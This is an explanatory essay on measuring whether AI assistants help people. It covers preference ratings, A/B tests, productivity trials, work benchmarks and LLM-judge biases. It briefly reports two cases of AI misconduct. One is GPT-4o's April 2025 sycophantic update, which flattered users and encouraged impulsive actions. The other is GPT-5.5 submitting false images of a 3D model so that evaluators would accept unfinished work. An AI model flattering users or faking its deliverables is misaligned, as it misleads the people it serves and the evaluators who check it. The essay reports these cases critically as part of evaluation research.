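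Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Different people therefore tested the two plans, and some were better at maths or trivia than others. To separate a user's skill from a plan's quality, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (θ − β)))

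where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. Suppose γ is 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0 with the better plan and 1 with the worse one. A skilled user (θ = 1) succeeds 73% of the time with the better plan and 50% with the worse. A weaker user (θ = −1) succeeds 27% and 12% of the time. If most of the skilled users happened to get the worse plan, its raw success rate could be higher than the better plan's. The method avoids this error by estimating each person's skill from their results on all the questions they attempted.

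A similar equation covers the time people took when they answered correctly, so a plan that leads to faster solutions also counts as less difficult. Since both plans are for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful. The researchers reached the same conclusion with simple averages of accuracy and time.

The table shows how often various predictors identified the more helpful plan. Guessing would score 50%.

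| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users who compared the plans | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| GPT-4o's own results when following the plans | 57% | 63% |

With 150 questions of each type, these percentages have a margin of error of about 8 points, so neither result for users is clearly better than guessing.

The majority was often wrong, and individuals also seemed unable to tell which plan suited them personally. Participants were randomly assigned either the plan they had chosen or the other one, and their accuracy and speed were about the same in both cases.

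One of the maths questions asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game if she scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. Most users chose a plan that works with totals. Free throws account for 60 points and two-pointers for 150, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and so 3 per game. The other plan divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Both plans are correct, but only 30% of those who used the popular one got the answer right first time, while everyone who used the other did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the first plan because adding up before dividing is familiar advice. Its larger numbers may also have made mistakes more likely.

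In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly. For example, one person had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and used six instead of seven. Such mistakes are hard to foresee when reading a plan. People's choices depended partly on features they could see at once, such as a small number of steps and, in trivia, words repeated from the question. The measured features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences but at most 5% of the variation in how much plans helped them.

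### How much the plans experiment proves

Balepur and colleagues conclude that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for their plans. This is too strong, because only about seven or eight people used each plan, too few to identify the better one reliably. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time with one plan and 60% with the other. With eight users per plan and ties counted as half, the better plan would come out ahead about 81% of the time. Someone who always recognised the better plan would therefore score only 81%, and someone who recognised it 60% of the time would score 56%, the same as users did on trivia. The comparison of chosen and unchosen plans avoids this problem because it uses thousands of attempts and doesn't need to establish which plan was better. It could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

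The experiment also differs from ordinary use of an assistant. The researchers could measure success because their questions had known answers, whereas the tenant's question has none. A model that simply gave the answer would usually be more useful than one that supplied a plan, but the rules prohibited this. The models date from 2024, and the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. Each pair of plans came from one model, so the differences may have been subtler than those between a poor assistant and a good one. On the other hand, participants were about to answer the questions themselves and were told to choose whatever would help them most, so they had more reason to think about results than the company's raters do.

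When raters' choices depend only weakly on which answer helps more, the company's 54% win rate is very hard to interpret. Suppose raters choose B's answer 56% of the time when it is the more helpful one and 44% of the time otherwise. A 54% win rate then means that B's answer is more helpful for 83% of prompts. But B may also have an attractive style that wins some votes regardless of how helpful its answers are. If that raises both rates by 4 points, to 60% and 48%, the same win rate means that B's answer is more helpful for only half the prompts. If the rates are 62% and 50%, it is more helpful for only a third. The company can't tell these cases apart without measuring how much the answers helped.

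### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to a version that people had liked in tests. The company withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared too much towards pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

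Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of ChatGPT's users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers who had talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company released the model despite the testers' concerns because users seemed to like it.

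OpenAI believes several changes to the model's training combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores the model's answers during training, which makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is the company's early assessment, and it didn't publish the test results.

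The ratings also made the A/B test less independent than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side choices and patterns of use. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-ups, a rise in thumbs-ups shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that the answers are more useful.

Feedback from users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored reactions after the release and concluded by Sunday, April 27 that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The company hasn't said what share of users complained. A few strong objections can reveal a problem that is hard to see in an average, particularly when most people enjoy the flattery.

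Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would probably help with flattery that becomes tiresome, but it might not help someone who remains grateful for encouragement to make a bad decision.

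### Believing that a tool saved time

People can also misjudge a tool's benefits after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

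Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers reported their own time for each task, so their mistake was in estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI. A tenant who feels that an assistant saved an afternoon is making the same kind of guess.

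These results apply to experienced people working on code they knew well with early-2025 tools, and they are out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

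The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people willing to give up AI tools. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR considers the results unreliable and is redesigning the experiment.

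The programmers' expectations still had some value. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. People may therefore have some idea of where a tool helps them, even if they misjudge how much. This also suggests that including the tasks the programmers withheld would have raised the estimate.

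AI can speed up people's work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expected such a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. If a researcher builds an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, they have worked ten times as fast, but the chart may be worth less than an hour of other work.

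Even the reports of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. The survey is also unlikely to represent technical workers as a whole, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

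### What a live test can record

The company could run its own A/B test, giving each user one of the two versions at random. Real users know their own circumstances, so the test wouldn't depend on raters guessing what a tenant needs. But the company would see only what people do inside its product, which can be ambiguous. A tenant who gets a good letter on the first attempt may close the chat and not return for months, while a tenant who gets a confusing answer may send five more messages. Continued use over several months is better evidence, because people tend to abandon a tool that repeatedly fails them, but they may also keep using one out of habit or because it flatters them.

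Popularity on public websites raises a similar problem. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with other answers to the same questions. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more strikingly expressed, and to contain slightly less explicit reasoning. The researchers treat votes as a sign of engagement, not a direct measure of preference. A developer who rewarded such votes might get livelier advice about rent, but would have no reason to expect more accurate advice.

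The company could measure success by asking tenants a month later whether the landlord had agreed to a smaller increase. Suppose landlords agree 40% of the time after a letter from A and 44% after one from B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the company would need replies from about 2,400 tenants for each version. If one tenant in ten replied, the company would have to contact 24,000 per version. Tenants with good news might also be more likely to reply.

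### Work that a client would accept

A natural test of paid work is whether the client accepts it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, any files needed, and a finished version by a professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but some work met every criterion and was still below professional standards.

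When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That figure may already be out of date, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded Fable in November. The more than sixfold rise is a large improvement in producing work that looks acceptable to a careful evaluator, but better models didn't cause all of it. For the July results, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. Customers benefit from such additions just as much as from a better model, but a comparison of two models should hold them constant.

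The evaluators' reliability also matters more now than it did at the start. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the original study, but this is weak evidence that they could recognise good work. Nearly all the projects were unacceptable, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of them would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex. They also checked every project marked as successful, which was a sensible precaution when there were so few.

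The index measures success at delivering a product but not the product's lasting benefit. Its clients are imaginary. An evaluator spent 11.4 minutes on average deciding whether a project was acceptable, while a real client might discover a fault after weeks of use. Even an attentive evaluator can be misled by appearances. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 submitted false images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could see the deception. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

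A different standard can lead to a very different conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An employer may need work that fits its own methods and requires little checking, which is more than a freelance client would ask for.

### Predicting long-term effects from behaviour

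Lasting effects are the hardest to observe, so some researchers look for behaviour that is likely to cause them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues assembled 809 measures of how a model treats people, in areas such as learning, health and relationships. Each measure describes a behaviour, such as helping a student to reason towards a solution, which is classified as desirable or undesirable based on published research or expert opinion. Helping the student in this way is classified as desirable. The researchers simulated six conversations per measure with each of ten models, 48,540 in total, and an LLM judge decided whether the behaviour occurred.

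The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The models differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviour (a range of 38.6 percentage points) than in showing desirable behaviour (15.9 points). Their ranking also changed depending on how the measures were weighted.

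In 83.3% of a sample of cases, a majority of the experts agreed with the judge (kappa 0.67). This is evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviours, but no real user took part, so it doesn't show that the conversations improved anyone's life. The link to lasting benefit comes from the earlier research behind each measure, which may have involved different people, tasks or models. A high score on learning is a reason to expect that students would learn more, and a trial with real students could test that.

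### Why preferences still matter

An evaluator who cared only about outcomes would make different mistakes. When people ask for a story or want to chat, much of the benefit is enjoying the answer. Even in practical matters, they have aims that an outcome measure may leave out. A tenant may prefer a gentle letter because the landlord is a neighbour, even knowing that a firmer one would probably save more money. If the company counted only the reduction in rent, it would treat this choice as an error.

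METR's programmers may have had similar reasons for refusing to give up AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. People may reasonably want a tool that makes work less tiring, even if it saves no time. The trials measured time, so they can show that many of these programmers misjudged how much faster AI made them, but not that preferring it was a mistake.

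Measures of lasting benefit can also be paternalistic. ImpactBench rewards a model for supporting a user's learning. A tenant who learns to write such letters may well be better off next year, but one whose reply is due tomorrow may just want a finished letter. Balepur and colleagues compare the danger to being told to eat one's vegetables. They still want developers to train models on evidence of what helps people, while allowing for users' preferences about how that help is given.

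For many requests, it isn't clear which outcome to measure. The tenant could end up with a lower rent and a hostile landlord, or with the full increase and a promise of repairs. People would disagree about which result is better, just as raters disagree about the letters. Waiting longer doesn't settle this, and the models change in the meantime. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a study that followed tenants for a year would finish after OpenAI had replaced the version it tested.

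The company could keep its comparisons and follow up with a small sample of users to find out where approval is misleading. If tenants often chose firm letters that landlords rejected, the company could tell later users so before they choose. Those who had expected a firm letter to work better would probably change their minds. Others might still want one, perhaps because they would rather move than plead. The company would have little reason to count their choice as a mistake.

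## Human and model judges without an answer key

A judge could notice some faults in an answer before anyone acts on it. If B's reply to the tenant gives the wrong notice period, a local housing lawyer would see the mistake while reading. The company's 54% therefore depends on whether its judges can recognise such faults, and on what influences their choices when they can't.

### One comparison by a person

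Suppose a rater sees the tenant's question with two answers side by side. A's answer says that the rules vary by location and suggests checking the lease and contacting a local tenants' organisation. B's answer says that the landlord must give 90 days' written notice and that increases above 10% are illegal. Both claims are false where the tenant lives.

The rater can tell by reading the answers whether each one addresses the question, is clear and avoids contradicting itself. To check B's claims, the rater would have to know where the tenant lives, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then find and understand the law. A rater who does none of this may choose B because it sounds more knowledgeable. Exact figures often suggest that a person knows the subject, but they are weaker evidence in a language model's answer, because a model can write a false figure as fluently as a true one.

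Checking also takes time. At three minutes each, 1,000 comparisons take 50 hours. At 15 minutes each, which might be enough to look up the main claims, they take 250 hours, and raters paid per comparison have little reason to spend that long. Suppose B makes a confident false claim in 100 of its 1,000 answers, while A's answers to the same prompts are cautious and correct. If raters who don't check the claims choose B in 70 of those pairs and a lawyer would have chosen it in 10, using the lawyer's verdicts would reduce B's wins from 540 to 480, a win rate of 48%.

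Good reference materials can partly make up for a rater's lack of expertise. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Their marks agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), and the paper argues that the task didn't require specialised legal training. The tenant's question has no official answer, but a rater with the lease and the local rules could at least catch B's false claims.

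Specialists can be swayed by appearances too. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people who had written AI papers to compare literature reviews on topics they knew. The researchers warned them against common mistakes such as giving too much weight to fluent writing, treating many citations as good coverage, and accepting generic suggestions for future research. After these warnings, the experts preferred the human-written review in 77% of comparisons between a human and an AI review, excluding ties.

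### The same comparison by a model

An LLM judge receives one prompt containing an instruction, the question and both answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical instruction, in which the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It should ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its choice briefly, and end with a verdict in a fixed format. A program then extracts the verdict and adds it to the count.

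Under this instruction, the judge must reward depth and detail but ignore length, which is hard to do consistently because more detailed answers are usually longer. The judge must also assess accuracy without a reference to check the answers against. It has only what it learned in training, which may include a lot of housing law but not where this tenant lives.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example of an error that a judge can miss. A user asked what people typically pay to build an extra storey on a home. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this reply, which looked sensibly cautious on its own, found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to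 $300 per square foot.

A more capable judge didn't solve this problem. Kumar and colleagues had three models check 1,100 claims, with and without the documents the claims were supposed to reflect. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of correct claims it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. All three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

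The best-known figure in favour of LLM judges comes from a 2023 study, cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. The human raters usually had no more to check answers against than the judges did, so both could have preferred the same confident mistake. On the literature reviews, standard LLM judges ranked the AI systems quite differently from the expert raters (a rank correlation of 0.467). The judges did particularly badly on the structure of the reviews and the quality of the research suggestions.

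The company could ask its judge to score each answer separately, but that also has problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts. The same answer often received different scores on different runs, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. If nearly every answer gets 9 out of 10, the scores are little help in telling whether B is better than A. Comparing the answers side by side avoids much of this clustering, but then the judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first.

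### Order, length and familiar text

An LLM judge comparing two answers may change its choice when their order is reversed. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed results for 27 models on a test of this bias. The best, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, still changed its choice in 19.8% of pairs.

A bias of that size could produce a larger lead than the company's. Suppose A and B are equally good, the judge always sees B's answer first, and it picks the first answer whenever its choice depends on order. B then wins all of the 19.8% of pairs where order matters and half of the other 80.2%, for a win rate of 59.9%. Putting each version first in a random half of the pairs would bring the expected win rate back to 50%. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it shows which verdicts depend on order, so the company can count them as ties. Neither method would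 correct a preference for long answers, which stays the same in both orders.

Suppose again that the versions are equally good, but B's answer is longer in 80% of pairs and the judge picks the longer answer 57% of the time. B's win rate is then

0.80 × 0.57 + 0.20 × 0.43 = 0.456 + 0.086 = 0.542

or about 54%. The company could look for this by calculating the win rate separately for the 800 pairs in which B's answer is longer and the 200 in which A's is. B wins 57% of the 800 and 43% of the 200. Giving both groups equal weight yields 50%, which is a simple form of length correction. The corrected figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the original, because half of it rests on only 200 pairs.

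If B's answers are longer because they explain the tenant's legal options and A's don't, correcting for length removes a real advantage. To find out whether the extra length adds useful content, someone has to read a sample of the longer answers, or shorten them without removing content and repeat the comparison.

LLM judges also tend to favour their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work linking this self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not just to which model wrote it. Choosing a judge from another developer may therefore not be enough to avoid this bias. If the company had trained B partly on answers from the judge model, B's style would probably be more familiar to the judge than A's, even though the judge wrote neither answer.

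### How the judge's mistakes change the win rate

Mistakes that are equally likely to hurt either version make a real difference look smaller. Suppose B's answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge identifies the better answer 70% of the time, whichever version wrote it. B wins 70% of the pairs in which it is better and 30% of the others:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

The company's 54% could therefore be an understatement. If the judge were right only 60% of the time, a win rate of 54% would mean that B was better in 70% of pairs. Such mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, but they don't on average put the worse version ahead as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

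A judge whose mistakes favour one version can make that version appear better when the two are equally good. Suppose A and B each write the better answer in half the pairs, and the judge recognises it 74% of the time when B wrote it but only 66% of the time when A did. The judge is still right in 70% of pairs overall. But B wins 74% of the pairs in which its answer is better and 34% of those in which it is worse, so its overall win rate is again 54%. To interpret a win rate, the company therefore needs to know both how accurate the judge is and which version its mistakes favour.

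Judges often err more in one direction than the other. In *Beyond Case Law*, an LLM judge that was given the official answers agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were correct but not very specific. Such a judge could underrate a model version that gives short, general answers, even if people would accept those answers.

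### What a reference answer does

A reference answer can help a judge recognise mistakes. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They examined what the judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges gave wrong answers too much credit, perhaps because a judge that doesn't know the answer relies on how plausible the text sounds.

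In open-ended tasks, however, a reference can make judgments worse. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 632 sentences, 320 of which human annotators had marked as wrong, from news summaries. The judge saw the source (the original article), a reference (a summary written by a person), both or neither. In a separate experiment, the same model checked answers to factual questions with one correct answer each. It always saw the question, and the source was a passage containing the relevant facts. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

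| What the judge had to compare with | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The reference was even more useful than the source for the factual questions. For the summaries, it didn't help on its own, and adding it to the article undid most of the article's benefit. With both, the judge found 93% of the errors, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%.

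Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable answers, since two good summaries of an article can select different facts. If a summary correctly reports a fact that the reference leaves out, a judge that relies on the reference will treat that fact as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues suggest the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article, but they didn't test this explanation.

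The result for summaries comes from one collection of articles and one fairly cheap model, though it held up when the researchers repeated the tests that included a reference. A reference helps the judge on factual questions partly because a correct answer usually repeats it. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to give the company's judge a sample letter to the landlord. The judge might mark down an answer for explaining notice periods just because the sample letter doesn't. The lease and the local rules would be more useful, since any good answer has to be consistent with them.

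Without a reference, Kumar and colleagues' judge was too harsh, flagging 80% of correct sentences, while Kranti and Vajjala's judges were too generous. The instructions may account for much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of error types to look for and, on the summaries, counted an error if the judge reported it in any of three runs. A judge asked to find errors will probably report more of them than one asked to give a grade. A company can't assume that leaving out the reference always shifts the verdicts in the same direction.

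References can also be wrong or incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 26 answers that a dataset had marked incorrect but human annotators judged correct after checking the facts. LLM judges that saw only the dataset's references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Judges with facts retrieved from other sources gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

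A judge may also disregard a correct reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges tend to do this when the reference conflicts with what they learned in training. This is a particular risk for facts that have recently changed, such as a new limit on rent increases. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the result for news summaries, because a judge is unlikely to have learned anything in training that conflicts with the details of an article it hasn't seen.

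### Judging research proposals

Some judgments depend on expertise that is hard to put into a reference or a source document. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. They also recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each question, four of these researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

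The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. The proposal this researcher preferred counts as the right choice. To estimate how well experts would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

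Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models in August 2026, at 60%. The others ranged from 41% to the high 50s, close enough to 50% that random guessing might explain their scores.

Even Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence that it can recognise what experts prefer. If 19 models had guessed independently on each of the 92 pairs, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. As it used more computation to reason, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it compared the proposals in pairs, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. Both experiments used the same 92 pairs, so their results are not fully independent.

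The experts found the task difficult too. Before discussion, they agreed with other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues report that discussing the pairs and counting only strongly confident judgments raised agreement to 68%. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the rise could be chance. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores improved agreement most clearly. The 77% estimate therefore applies to pairs on which one expert had a firm opinion, and experts would agree less often on a typical pair.

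The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing, so a model could in principle lose marks for disagreeing with an expert who was wrong.

Baig and colleagues identified two reasons for the models' poor results. First, the order of the proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points. Second, the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although both people and models had been told not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs, on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This fault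 would matter less for the tenant, who does want an answer to the question. *TASTE* is therefore evidence about a particular kind of expert judgment and may understate how well models judge everyday advice.

### Why consistent verdicts can be wrong

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, though evaluators may check consistency instead because accuracy is so hard to measure. A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict on every run, whichever answer it saw first, and would always agree with a second judge that used the same rule.

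*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a case in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Repeated runs reveal a judge's random mistakes, but averaging more runs does not remove the mistakes it makes every time.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a more sophisticated measure of consistency can also fail. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each containing some of ten specified points, so he knew the correct verdict on every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points each answer contained. From the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Zhu calculated KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that is higher when answers containing one point also tend to contain the others. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

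KR-20 depended far more on the choice of answers than on the judge. As a measure of the judge's reliability, it would have been the same for Haiku as for a perfect judge, even though Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked, while missing only 0.1% of the points they contained. In simulations with the same overall error rate, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed from one another.

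Agreement between different models doesn't prove that they are accurate either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. All had the official marking rules and a reference answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners.

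The models appear more reliable than the examiners only because of five answers to one question. The official rules don't specify how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law. On the disputed answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 marks out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the 26 models gave marks in or near the higher range, and none reproduced the stricter examiner's marking. On the other ten answers, the three leading models agreed with each other as well as the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.75 for both groups.

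With only three examiners and 15 essays, the study can't establish how common the stricter view is. But it shows that a panel of models can look unanimous when qualified people are divided. Choosing the judge that best matches the average examiner would make this worse, because that method would rule out any model that graded like the minority.

### Better evidence and larger panels

Fact-checking tools address one cause of the judges' mistakes. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that a misleading answer can't influence the search. It accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults the retrieved facts. They tested it on 998 new answers to factual questions, 400 of which people also checked. Its balanced error, the average of its errors on correct and incorrect answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for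 the best of eight other graders. FactForm gave more credit than that grader to correct answers (an error of 0.082 against 0.198), but also to incorrect ones (0.073 against 0.027).

A judge needs evidence that fits the question. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a document for a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per correct answer, up from 12.4 with no document. With the right document, it made 7.5. A judge given another country's housing law might therefore do more harm than one given no law. Finding the right passage matters more than supplying a lot of text. Given only the three sentences most relevant to each claim, about a tenth of the source, the judge found nearly as many errors as it did with the whole source.

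Poor evidence does more damage if the assistant revises its answers in response to the judge. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models had to follow instructions that a program could check, and at first they met 84% of the requirements. After one round of feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met only 70%. They met 87% when they were told to revise their answers but given no feedback.

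Fact-checking can show that the notice period in B is wrong, but not whether a polite letter is more useful to the tenant than a correct explanation of the law. To judge that, the company might use several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 78% of the time, but only 70% if they always made the same mistakes.

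Evidence on panels of model judges is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human raters better than one large model did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges scoring answers against written criteria shared many errors, and that a panel of three never beat the best single judge. That comparison somewhat favoured the single judge, because the researchers identified the best one using the same answers on which they compared it with the panel. Panels probably help most when the models have different weaknesses. If all the models favour long, confident answers, combining them won't correct that bias.

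### Calibrating a judge on expert verdicts

Expert raters with enough time and the right documents can catch mistakes that other judges miss, but they are too expensive for most comparisons. A cheaper approach is to have experts judge a sample and use their verdicts to calibrate an LLM judge (adjust its instructions, training or results). Zhao and colleagues gave a model examples of expert judgments on similar literature reviews. This raised the correlation between the model's ranking of AI systems and the experts' ranking from 0.467 to about 0.78, which is about the level of agreement among the experts themselves.

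Examples don't always teach a judge what the evaluator intends. On *TASTE*, examples of researchers' preferences helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggested that they often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A calibrated judge may learn the habits of the people who supplied the examples, so the company should test it against other experts' judgments and on new kinds of prompts.

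Another option is to train a model judge further on many past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that 11 leading models barely beat chance at sorting research pitches in management into four levels of quality. Models trained further on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. But they were trained to match what journals had published, so they may also have learned the journals' fashions. No comparable record exists of which letters worked for tenants.

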